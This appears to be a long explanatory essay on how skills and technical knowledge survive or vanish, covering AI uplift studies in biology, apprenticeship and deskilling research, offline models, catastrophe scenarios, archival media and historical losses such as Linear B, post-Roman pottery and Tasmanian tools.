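Compilers throw away the original programmers' comments and often the names they chose, so the recovered code shows what the game does but not why they built it that way. AI made the code easier to recover, but it also helped break up the group of hobbyists who knew how to recover it by hand. Encounter complained that people were taking over unfinished projects, completing them with AI and contributing almost nothing in return.

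### Novices in the laboratory

Laboratory work has to be done by hand, and no program can check it in seconds. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with such work, because they were concerned that it could teach amateurs dangerous skills. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

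Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), though the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how people move their hands.

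Only nine people finished the trial, too few to detect a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, and later ones are much stronger. But at around the same time, novices with AI did far better on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), they beat novices without AI on seven of eight sets of these tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

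### Ide's model of lost apprenticeships

If people still learn manual and other tacit skills mainly from other people, AI's effect on the jobs where they learn matters. Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, built a model in which people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts need help with routine tasks, some of which machines do and the rest novices do. Each novice ends up with the skill of the expert they worked for. Novices therefore compete to work for the best experts, while the weakest experts cannot afford to hire anyone and stop producing. Skill grows because each generation learns only from the more skilled experts of the previous one.

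A simplified version shows how automation changes this. Suppose there are as many novices as experts, every working expert employs n novices, and an expert's output is proportional to skill. Then only one expert in n can work. Suppose also that the share of experts with more than x times the minimum skill is 1/x^θ, where a higher θ means that great skill is rarer. The least skilled working expert is at the point where this share equals 1/n, so x = n^(1/θ). Since novices learn only from experts above that point, skill grows in each generation by the factor

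g = n^(1/θ)

With n = 8 and θ = 3, skill doubles every generation. If machines take over half of the novices' tasks, n falls to 4 and the growth factor of skill, g, falls from 2 to about 1.59. Twice as many experts can now work, so output immediately rises by 59 percent even though the extra experts are less skilled, but it then grows more slowly than before.

| Generation | Output with 8 novices per expert | Output with 4 novices per expert |
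|---|---|---|
| When automation arrives | 100 | 159 |
| 1 later | 200 | 252 |
| 2 later | 400 | 400 |
| 3 later | 800 | 635 |

Growth slows because half the novices who would have worked for the best experts now learn from weaker ones. Unemployment is not a cause, since every novice has a job in both columns. With 30-year generations, annual growth falls from about 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent. The inputs are invented, and the simplified version ignores what the machines cost.

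Novices in Ide's model would pay to keep their places with the best experts, since those places raise their later earnings. But they have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skills, so they can offer only their labour, which automation has made less useful.

Automation can also raise growth in the model if it saves experts enough supervision time for each to run more projects and train more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the gloomier case better, because junior workers have done relatively badly in the occupations most exposed to it. Nobody has yet tracked the most important step, which is whether the displaced juniors went on to learn from weaker experts.

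The model also assumes that novices get tacit knowledge only from the expert beside them. That looks doubtful for customer support, where an AI assistant passed on some of the best workers' habits, but more plausible for laboratory work, where AI helped novices much less.

### Skills that people stop practising

Experts in Ide's model never lose their skill, but real experts may if they rely on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors had all done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

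The study was not randomised, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period, and tired doctors may miss more. Even with AI, doctors in that period found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without AI in the earlier period. This suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

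Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a randomised experiment in 2025 with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better during practice than students who practised without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam where no chatbot was allowed. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm.

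The customer-support workers seem to have learned from their AI assistant, because when it broke down they still did better than they had before the company introduced it. They had to read each suggestion and decide whether to use it, while many students probably just asked for the answer. Whether people lose skills to AI may depend mostly on how much of the work they still do themselves.

### Models stored offline

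Several developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can store a model and use it offline. The file size in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. At four bits per weight, a common setting for home use, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes and one with 70 billion, 35 gigabytes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, has 671 billion weights and needs about 336 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

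Most small models use every weight to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so their top speed is about the computer's memory read speed divided by the size of the model file. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can produce up to 25 tokens a second with the 4-gigabyte model, but fewer than three with the 35-gigabyte one.

Power is not the main obstacle to running a small model on a laptop. A 500-word answer is about 670 tokens, which takes 27 seconds to generate at 25 tokens a second. If the laptop draws 50 watts, that uses less than 0.4 watt-hours. A 100-watt solar panel with four hours of full sun produces 400 watt-hours a day. Even if charging loses a quarter of that, the rest is enough for about 800 answers.

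Errors are a bigger problem. In 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions chosen because its earlier models got them wrong. Its GPT-4o model answered 38 percent correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o mini fewer than 9 percent. Everyday questions are easier and newer models do better, but small models still tend to store fewer rare facts than large ones, and someone restoring an old industrial process would need many such facts.

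Small error rates also add up over a long procedure. If each of 20 steps has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all 20 are right only 36 percent of the time. A wrong step reads as fluently as a correct one, so a beginner can't easily spot it.

Storing the original documents with the model reduces this risk. Kiwix, a non-profit project, distributes all of English Wikipedia with pictures as a file of roughly 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The model can then help people find the right page, and they can check its answer against the text. The combination would still be most useful to people with some related experience. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 73 of the 77 novices with AI did not finish the core tasks in eight weeks, although they had leading models of the time, the internet and a fully equipped laboratory.

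## What would survive a catastrophe

The type of catastrophe would determine how much use survivors could make of a stored AI model or anything else left to them. A pandemic could kill most people and leave the libraries and factories standing. A cyberattack could erase data without hurting anyone. A solar storm or a long war at sea could cut off power and trade for years but leave almost everyone alive and the books intact.

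### Three kinds of loss

A pandemic that killed 99 percent of people would leave about 80 million survivors, with roughly a hundred times as many tools and buildings per head as before. They could live off old goods for years. Institutions would do much worse than libraries or machines. In a firm of 14 people, about the average size in the German study of worker deaths, the chance that two or more would survive is about 0.8 percent. A company with 10,000 employees would have about 100 left, from many departments. They would know something of each other's work, but they could not run a large plant day and night.

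If all records vanished and nobody died, many workplaces could carry on for a while. Operators know the settings they use every day, and engineers could write these down again. Teachers could rewrite the textbooks. But nobody has ever remembered the layout of a chip with billions of transistors, so a firm that lost the file would have to design the chip again. If the software inside machines vanished too, most modern factories and telephone networks would stop the same day. If it survived, people could copy programs out of the machines, and they could measure old parts to replace missing drawings.

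If trade and power failed, firms would at first keep their staff, their staff's knowledge and their paper files, but they would lack electricity and the materials that other firms make. A chip foundry would have engineers and machines but no fresh photoresist, and nobody could switch on the servers that held its process settings. If power and shipping came back within a few months, most firms could probably restart with some trouble. After 30 years, most of the people who had done the work would have retired or died, with no working plant in which to train successors. A long interruption would therefore have much the same effect as a loss of people, and the studies of organisational forgetting suggest that knowledge would begin to decline within months.

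| Carrier | Most people die | Records vanish | Trade and power fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A few scattered holders of each speciality, or none | All holders, who can rewrite what they use often | All holders, who slowly get out of practice |
| Institutions | Fragments of large organisations and almost no small firms | Working routines | Colleagues who know each other but have little to do |
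| Records | Nearly everything, for as long as it stays legible | Whatever people remember or can read off equipment | Paper, and digital files wherever someone has power |
| Equipment | Far more than survivors can run or maintain | Machines that do not depend on missing software | Machines without power, parts or materials |

A nuclear war would probably cause the loss of people, institutions and records all at once. That would be worse than the three losses added together, because people normally replace lost records, and records help train new people.

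### The odds for a single speciality

The first loss allows some arithmetic. Suppose a share s of the population survives at random, and n people hold a speciality. Each holder dies with probability 1 − s, so all of them die with probability (1 − s)^n. The chance that at least one survives is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If a random 1 percent of people survive, a speciality with 50 holders has a 39.5 percent chance of keeping at least one, and a speciality with 500 holders has a 99.3 percent chance. But a technology needs many specialities at once. If it needs 100 specialities with 500 holders each, the chance that all of them keep at least one holder is 52 percent. If it needs 1,000 such specialities, the chance is 0.14 percent.

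| Holders of each speciality | One speciality keeps a holder | All of 100 do | All of 1,000 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 52% | 0.14% |
| 1,150 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% |

Between the last two rows, slightly more than doubling the number of holders makes the loss of at least one speciality very unlikely instead of almost certain. With 500 holders per speciality, the chance of keeping all 1,000 is 0.14 percent, but survivors would on average lose only about seven, which they might relearn from books and from people with related skills. With 50 holders per speciality, they would lose about 600. Some important specialities, such as nuclear weapons design, belong in the top row.

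The result depends mainly on the expected number of surviving holders, s times n. Fifty holders at a 10 percent survival rate give about the same result as 500 at 1 percent, since about five people survive in both cases.

All this assumes that each holder's fate is independent of the others', which is seldom true of colleagues. If all 500 holders work at one site with a 1 percent chance of surviving, the speciality also has a 1 percent chance. If they work at ten separate sites, each with a 1 percent chance, the speciality's chance is 9.6 percent. The average number of survivors is five in every case, but independent holders almost always include a few survivors, while a single site very rarely leaves a large group of them and otherwise leaves none.

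Concentration also has an advantage, because when a single site escapes, 500 colleagues survive together with their machines. But suppose a catastrophe leaves only one of 100 regions. The survivors would have all 1,000 specialities if every region had a few holders of each, but only ten if each region had concentrated on ten of its own. For advanced chips, the real world is closer to the second arrangement, since one German company makes the mirrors and one Dutch company makes the machines that use them.

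### Why one survivor is not a working team

The formula counts a speciality as saved if a single holder survives, which is a generous standard. If a working group needs at least five people, the chance that five or more of 500 holders survive is 56 percent, and the chance that all 100 specialities keep that many is practically zero.

Five survivors would also probably be strangers. If a catastrophe killed 99 percent of people at random, the chance that every member of a particular team of five survived would be one in ten billion. After a pandemic that deadly, nearly every survivor would be in the position of the American inventors who had lost a close collaborator.

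Surviving specialists would first have to find each other. Five specialists among 80 million survivors might live on four continents, and most of the colleagues who knew what they could do would be dead. Someone who needed a specialist in vacuum pumps would have no obvious way to learn that one was alive 3,000 kilometres away.

An expert who did turn up would know only part of the process, like the former ASML engineers in China who could not make the mirrors. A lone expert would also have to split each day between doing the work and teaching it. If the training took ten years, an illness in the ninth could end the speciality. Survivors with one expert in each speciality would therefore have a good start at relearning a technology, but they could not yet practise it.

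### How copies keep a text alive

Records can outlast their authors, though they need more than luck. At least one copy has to stay legible, survivors need a machine if the copy requires one, and somebody has to understand the contents. If c copies each have a chance p of lasting, the chance that survivors can use the record is roughly

[1 − (1 − p)^c] × m × r

Survivors can use a record only if a copy lasts, they have a machine to read it and somebody can interpret it. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 1 percent chance of lasting, at least one almost certainly will. But if the chance of having a machine is one in ten and the chance that somebody can interpret the record is one in two, the survivors still have only a 5 percent chance of using it, and making more copies would not help.

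Medieval books offer good measurements of the first factor. In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) counted the surviving copies of heroic and chivalric stories, such as the romances about King Arthur, in six languages. They listed 3,648 manuscripts of 799 works. To estimate how many works had vanished, they borrowed a method from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species they have failed to see. Works that survive in a single copy came close to disappearing. If there are many of these, many others probably did disappear. The estimate is

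lost works ≥ f1² / (2 × f2)

where f1 is the number of works with exactly one surviving copy and f2 the number with two. These were 326 and 143, so at least 372 works have gone, and the original total was about 1,170. On this estimate 68 percent of the works survive. An extension of the method puts the original number of manuscripts at about 40,600, of which only 9 percent survive.

The works had an average of 35 copies each. If every work had had exactly 35 copies, each with a 9 percent chance of surviving, 96 percent of the works would have survived instead of 68 percent. Much of the difference probably arose because scribes copied some stories very often and others only a few times. Many French stories had few copies, and about 54 percent of French works survive. Irish scribes spread their copying more evenly, and 81 percent of Irish works survive. English works had the lowest survival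 rate, at 39 percent.

More specialities would also disappear if their holders were unevenly distributed. If half of 1,000 specialities had 950 holders each and the other half had 50, the average would still be 500. But if 1 percent of people survived, about 300 specialities would disappear, compared with about seven if each had 500 holders. Industrial records are probably copied as unevenly as French romances were. Thousands of libraries hold the same chemistry textbook, while a foundry keeps its process settings on a few of its own servers.

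Losses build up slowly even in quiet times. *On the transmission of texts* (2025) cites an estimate that western Europe lost about a quarter of its manuscripts per century, with 11 percent lost in the ninth century and 32 percent in the fourteenth and fifteenth. At 25 percent a century, half the copies are gone after about 240 years. The same survey puts the loss of books printed in the fifteenth century at 95.7 percent, similar to the 93 to 97 percent for plain manuscripts. Printing protected texts by producing more copies. If each copy has a 4.3 percent chance of surviving, a text with 300 printed copies is practically certain to survive, while one with five handwritten copies has only about a 20 percent chance.

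Owners took more care of expensive books. Kestemont and colleagues mention earlier estimates that about 7 percent of ordinary manuscripts from the Holy Roman Empire survive, compared with about 20 percent of the finer ones. People reused discarded manuscripts as tailors' measures and meat packaging, and someone used the pages of one story to stiffen a bishop's mitre. A worn workshop manual would have been an obvious candidate for reuse.

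### Web pages and storage media

Web pages disappear much faster. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* tested, in October 2023, just under a million pages that an internet archive had collected between 2013 and 2023. Of the pages from 2013, 38 percent were gone. The study counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine error codes that mean it no longer exists, so the true loss may be higher. Half the pages would be gone after 14 or 15 years if they disappeared at a steady rate, but about a fifth of the pages from 2021 were gone within two years, which suggests that many pages disappear early and the rest last much longer.

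Some web pages that have gone offline survive in archives. For *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Internet Archive staff looked up Pew's pages in the organisation's own collection, the Wayback Machine. They found copies of about 38 percent of the dead pages from 2013, which cuts the loss for that year from 38 percent of all pages to about 23 percent. The figures for recent years are better still, partly because the archive has taken in data from the same source as Pew's sample. Of the 5.4 million addresses that Pew supplied, another 18 percent were still online but had no copy in the Wayback Machine.

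Researchers also depend on fewer hosts. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) estimates that papers on the preprint server arXiv contain 4 to 6 million links to data and software, of which 0.8 to 1.2 million will probably stop working within three to five years. Since 2015, much of the growth in links has come from a handful of platforms, such as GitHub and Zenodo. The risk resembles that of the 500 experts at one site, because millions of records could be lost if one company failed.

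A long power cut would gradually erase solid-state drives, which store data as electrical charge that leaks away when they are unpowered. According to IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown*, the industry standard requires data-centre drives to keep their contents for only three months without power at 40°C. AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* gives the requirement for consumer drives as a year at 30°C. Both minimums apply to drives that have already written as much data as they are rated for, so a lightly used drive in a cool room should last much longer. Even so, a data centre left without power for 20 years would probably have lost some of its data.

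Engineers have developed media that last longer. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* describes writing data with very short laser pulses into 2-millimetre plates of borosilicate glass, the material of oven doors. The researchers aged the written glass artificially and estimated that the data should last at least 10,000 years. Reading it takes a microscope, a camera and a machine-learning program that sorts out the overlapping marks, and nobody can buy the system yet. Black (2026), the project's research director, says in the presentation *Project Silica* that the research ended in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

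| Medium | How long it lasts | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Parchment | Centuries, with about a quarter of copies lost per century | Eyesight and the language |
| Solid-state drive without power | At least 3 months to 1 year at the end of its rated life | A computer and power |
| Backup tape | About 30 years | A matching tape drive, a computer and power |
| Archival film | 500 to 1,000 years | A magnifier for printed text, a scanner and a computer for data |
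| Glass | 10,000 years, by estimate | A microscope, a camera, a computer and decoding software |

Apart from tape, the media in this table that last longer mostly need more elaborate equipment to read. Glass would stay readable the longest, but only to people who already had computers and knew how the code worked.

### GitHub's vault in the Arctic

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has tried to meet all of these conditions. According to its *Arctic Code Vault*, it copied every active public project on 2 February 2020. Piql, a Norwegian company, wrote the 21-terabyte copy onto 186 reels of film. The reels lie 250 metres deep in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, halfway between mainland Norway and the North Pole.

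Most of the code is on the film as compressed patterns that look like QR codes. According to the BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works*, a single frame has about eight million pixels. Copying one by eye at a pixel per second, without a break, would take three months, so in practice reading the film takes a scanner and a computer. Each reel also carries a guide that people can read with a magnifier. Hackaday's *Why Did GitHub Ship All Our Software Off to the Arctic* (2020) points out that the guide starts by explaining what computers and software are, even though nobody could use the archive without decompression software.

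To fill this gap, GitHub added the Tech Tree, a collection of readable works about computers and the technologies behind them, with the full text of Wikipedia in five languages. Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree* quotes the programme's founding director, Jon Evans, calling it "not so much a guide as a collection of resources". Almost all of it was written for other purposes, and none of it for readers in the distant future. Those readers would have to work out which parts mattered, as Naur's compiler programmers did with far better help.

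GitHub also saved only the current version of each project's main code, leaving out earlier versions and the notes in which programmers explain why they made changes.

GitHub's film archive in Svalbard would be most useful after a catastrophe that destroyed digital records but left most people alive. If a cyberattack wiped the world's servers, the film would be untouched, and plenty of people would have scanners and know what source code is. After a pandemic that killed 99 percent of people, survivors would need a ship to reach Svalbard and a working computer to use what they found. The Internet Archive and Software Heritage keep two of GitHub's other copies, but both run on servers. Selected projects are also on film in libraries on three continents.

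The archive's other customers mostly deposit cultural material, such as manuscripts from the Vatican Library and a 3D scan of the Taj Mahal. The Jaguar Daimler Heritage Trust, which deposited engineers' drawings of historic cars, is a rare industrial example. Arctic World Archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard* reports that more than 25 organisations, including UNESCO, took part in a single deposit in February 2026, but does not mention any firm's manufacturing process.

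GitHub seems less worried about the film than about its future owners. Its *If you don't make it beautiful, it's for sure doomed* explains why the company put the reels in a decorated steel vault. The advice and the title came from Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. The survival of finely made manuscripts suggests that he may be right.

### Writing that disappeared with the palaces

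Two ancient collapses provide evidence about what happens to a skill when institutions fail but many of the people survive. One is the end of writing in Bronze Age Greece. Palace officials in Crete and mainland Greece kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script in which most signs stand for a syllable. The main palaces burned down around 1200 BCE. Archaeologists have found no writing in Greece from the next four centuries or so, before people there began using an alphabet in the eighth century BCE.

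Officials did not fire the tablets, and most of those that survive do so because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked the clay. They lay unread for more than 3,000 years. The archaeologist Arthur Evans found the first of them at Knossos in 1900, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Linear B Script*, and Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. The language was an early form of Greek, which helped. Steele (2024), in *Exploring Writing Systems and Practices in the Bronze Age Aegean*, notes that nobody has deciphered Linear A, the older script from which Linear B came. Linear A has about 1,500 inscriptions, against 6,000 in Linear B, and nobody knows its language. In the formula for records, r was zero for Linear B until 1952 and is still close to zero for Linear A.

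Even readable tablets would have taught a craftsman very little. One from Knossos lists chariot wheels, and another from Pylos lists sheep and pigs. Officials recorded what the palaces owned, and wheelwrights presumably learned their trade from other wheelwrights.

Writing was not an especially rare or difficult skill in Mycenaean Greece. Scholars can tell individual writers apart by their handwriting, and *Comments on Mycenaean Literacy* (Palaima 1987) gives 60 to 100 writers for Knossos, 33 to 45 for Pylos, 14 for Mycenae and 4 for Thebes, all from tablets that happened to survive. Without Knossos, whose tablets may be older, there were at least 51. If each of them had an independent one in ten chance of surviving, the chance that at least one lived would have been 99.5 percent. The deaths may not have been independent, since the writers worked at the places that burned. But several palaces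 fell, probably not all at the same moment, and it seems unlikely that everybody who could write died.

When the Mycenaean palaces stopped keeping accounts, the surviving writers of Linear B lost their only reason to practise and teach it. Palaima counted 4,806 inscriptions, of which at most nine had a purpose other than administration. As far as anyone knows, no Mycenaean ever scratched a full message or a joke on a broken pot, though later Greeks often did. The core of the script has 59 signs, so a parent could have taught it to a child, but apparently few saw any reason to.

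Cyprus makes a good comparison. Cypriots also used a syllabic script, with 55 or 56 signs, and its ancestor was in use there before 1200 BCE. They wrote it on offerings, gravestones and pottery, and in one case used it to record the terms of a contract. The script lasted until the late third century BCE, competing with the Greek alphabet for at least five centuries. Since the two syllabic scripts were about equally hard to learn, Palaima blames the loss of writing in Greece more on a narrow attitude to writing than on the script. Cyprus also seems to have come through the troubles around 1200 BCE better than Greece, which could explain part of the difference.

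The argument from silence has limits, as Palaima acknowledges. Archaeologists have mostly dug at palaces, and clay tablets last only if a fire bakes them. Some scholars think the Mycenaeans also wrote letters or laws on materials that have rotted away. Steele reviews the evidence, which includes a wooden writing tablet from a fourteenth-century BC shipwreck off the Turkish coast and bronze hinges from Pylos and Knossos that might belong to others. She finds the idea possible but unproven. If they did, the loss of writing would be harder to explain, since people who wrote private letters would have had a reason to keep writing without a palace.

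### Potters and masons in post-Roman Britain

Britain lost practical skills in the fifth century, after Roman rule ended. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, the Oxford historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues against the view that the Roman West changed peacefully into something new. Much of the evidence is pottery, which breaks easily but hardly ever decays. In an extract published by Oxford University Press (2005), he writes that the skill of making pots on a wheel disappeared all over Britain in the early fifth century and did not return for almost 300 years. Building in mortared stone or brick disappeared too, though he concedes that this may partly reflect a change in taste.

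Whole industries vanished, so Ward-Perkins rejects other historians' description of the decline as an "abatement", meaning that a similar economy went on working at a lower level. Boston College's notice of a book by its historian Robin Fleming, *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300-525 CE* (2021), gives a still longer list of losses, including much of the skill needed for smelting iron and copper, sawing planks, quarrying stone and tanning leather.

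Some archaeologists dispute parts of this picture, including its dates. As an essay on the history website Brewminate explains, archaeologists date Roman pots largely by the coins found with them, and hardly any new coins reached Britain after about 400. If a potter kept making the same bowls until 430, their sherds would look like those of the 390s, so an industry that declined over decades could seem to have stopped suddenly. Henrietta Quinnell in Cornwall, Mark Whyman in Yorkshire and James Gerrard in Dorset have all argued that potters kept up Roman traditions for some time after 400. Gerrard also thinks that most people went on farming much the same land, and that the end of Roman taxes may have left them better off. The prehistorian Francis Pryor also stresses how much of ordinary life continued.

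These objections weaken the case for a sudden disaster, but the potter's wheel still disappeared. Even if the industry ended in 430 rather than 400, more than two centuries passed without it. The cemetery at Spong Hill in Norfolk held more than 2,000 cremations, mostly from the fifth century, in pots shaped by hand. Gerrard's point about taxes concerns a different question, because farmers can be better off in a society that knows how to make fewer things.

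The loss of trade could do as much damage to Roman potters' skill as a plague, because they needed many customers to live from the craft. As an invented example, suppose a village of 50 households breaks five pots per household each year, and a potter with a wheel can throw 50 a day. Five days' work would supply the whole village for a year, so the potter would have to sell to dozens of villages to make a living. Roman potters relied on markets, roads and coins to do that. Without them, it made more sense to farm and shape a few pots by hand when the household needed them. The same reasoning applies to any method that pays only at a large scale.

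Roman walls were still standing all over the country, and people in western Britain went on using wheel-made pots that traders brought from the Mediterranean to places such as Tintagel in Cornwall. Neither the walls nor the pots were enough to revive the skills needed to make them. Benedict Biscop, a Northumbrian nobleman who founded a monastery at Wearmouth in 674, wanted a stone church in the Roman manner. According to the monk Bede, Biscop went to Gaul to find masons, and later sent for glassmakers, who taught their craft to the English. People in Gaul had kept these skills in use. After a worldwide catastrophe, survivors could send for teachers only if people in some region had kept the lost skills in use.

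## How many people it takes to keep or rebuild a technology

Benedict Biscop could send to Gaul for masons because enough people there had kept building in stone. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) derived a formula for the smallest population that can maintain a skill when each generation learns it by copying the one before.

### Copying the best expert

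Suppose everyone in a group builds canoes, some better than others. Each learner tries to copy the best builder. Most end up somewhat worse than that builder because they miss details or misunderstand what they see. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works, and the best of them becomes the builder the next generation copies.

Whether the canoes improve depends on the number of learners, N, and on how well they copy. The copying loss, α, is the distance by which the most common result falls short of the expert's skill. The spread, β, measures how much the learners' results differ from one another. Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, and the best of N people lies on average a further β ln N above that, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the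 present generation's peak is at a, then

average skill now = a + 0.577β

skill of the best person = a + 0.577β + β ln N

average skill of those who copy the best person = a + 0.577β + β ln N − α + 0.577β

The last line starts from the expert's skill, subtracts the copying loss to reach the learners' peak, and adds 0.577β to get from their peak to their average. Subtracting the first line from the last gives the change over one generation:

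change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Copying errors pull skill down. A large group makes up for them because its best member is further ahead of the average, and more variety among learners has the same effect. Setting the change to zero gives the critical population:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

| α/β (difficulty of copying) | Critical population | Change per generation with 800 learners, in units of β |
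|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +2.26 |
| 7 | 616 | +0.26 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.74 |
| 11 | 33,600 | −3.74 |

Each increase of one in α/β multiplies the critical population by about 2.7. In a group smaller than the critical population, people's work gradually gets worse until they are making something simpler, with a lower α/β, that a group their size can maintain.

The formula is less precise than it looks. Henrich hoped that archaeologists who make ancient tools by hand would one day estimate α and β, and without such measurements the ratios in the table are only examples. The ratio is also in the exponent, so a small error in it greatly changes the critical population. If the true ratio is within 10 percent of 7, the critical population could be between about 306 and 1,240.

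### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People across the strait, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had once made bone tools too. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Soon afterwards bone tools disappear from the record. Over the same period Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer.

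About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at the time of European contact. Men and women did different work, so Henrich halved that figure, then halved it again to leave out children. This gives 1,000 learners for each craft, or 800 without older people, who seldom take up new methods. In the table, 800 people slowly improve a skill with a ratio of 7 and lose one with a ratio of 9. The model can therefore explain why some Tasmanian crafts improved while others got worse. It can also explain why useful tools did not come back. A clever person might reinvent the fishing net, but in a small group the next generation would make a worse one.

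Critics dispute how much the Tasmanians lost. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) point out that the islanders are known to have given up only one type of artefact, bone points. The other missing tools may never have reached Tasmania. Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making baskets, waterproof shelters and canoes, which were harder. If an easy craft disappeared while harder ones survived, the model predicts the opposite of what happened. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich describes as crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming beside them.

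In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for the work they did. Henrich had tried to rule this out by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who ate similar food in a colder climate. The Fuegians had bows, harpoons, seal nets and sewn bark canoes, and made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps with seven different tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

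The comparison shows that climate alone did not make complex tools useless, but it doesn't show whether the population forgot such tools or never had them. Only forgetting them would directly parallel what might happen after a catastrophe.

### How the Polar Inuit got kayaks back

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland are a better example, because outsiders witnessed the recovery. Their ancestors arrived with kayaks and large skin boats. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries the group was cut off from other people, and when explorers described them in 1818 they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (pronged fishing spears). *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) cites one explorer who counted 140 people in the whole region in the 1850s and another who counted about 100 in the early 1860s.

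Around that time about 16 Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in Canada. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had fled north after killing two people, according to *Living in an oasis*. One of the migrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks and hunt from them, shoot reindeer with bows, spear salmon, and build snow houses with long entrance tunnels. The newcomers in turn adopted the Inughuit sledge because it was better than theirs.

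The Inughuit had already lost their kayaks by 1818, so an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people cannot have been the cause. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich blamed that epidemic in a well-known 2011 account. In *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015), Walls, Knudsen and Larsen used radiocarbon to date a kayak found in the region in 1921. They concluded that people there had used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period, which suggests that the skill disappeared within a few generations.

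Lack of wood could have been part of the reason. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* notes that the Inughuit stopped building kayaks and other things that needed wood after a period of isolation and a fall in their numbers. Nineteenth-century explorers later brought wood to trade. But snow tunnels need no wood, and the Inughuit had to learn to build those from the newcomers too, so a shortage of materials cannot explain everything.

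Population size alone does not explain the recovery either. By Henrich's way of counting, a group of 140 has about 35 learners of any craft done by one sex, enough to keep up only skills with a ratio below about 4.1. The group was no bigger when the newcomers arrived, yet it relearned the skills from a handful of teachers. Survivors of a catastrophe would not necessarily need thousands of practitioners to restart a craft if they could find a few.

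### Islands and laboratories

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, looked for the same effect among Pacific islanders at about the time of European contact. Earlier tests had used groups on continents, where researchers did not know how much neighbours learned from one another. Kline and Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island groups. Ridley says they scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a baited crab trap scored 16.

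The larger populations generally had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with 1,100 people in the data, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Between those two, each doubling of the population goes with about 24 percent more kinds of tools. There are exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people and 19 kinds, while Tikopia had 1,500 people and 22.

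Vaesen and colleagues suggest instead that such results occur because larger societies have more specialists, such as full-time carpenters, who become skilled through more practice. They also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, found the predicted link. Most of the others found that toolkits were more complex where the food supply was riskier.

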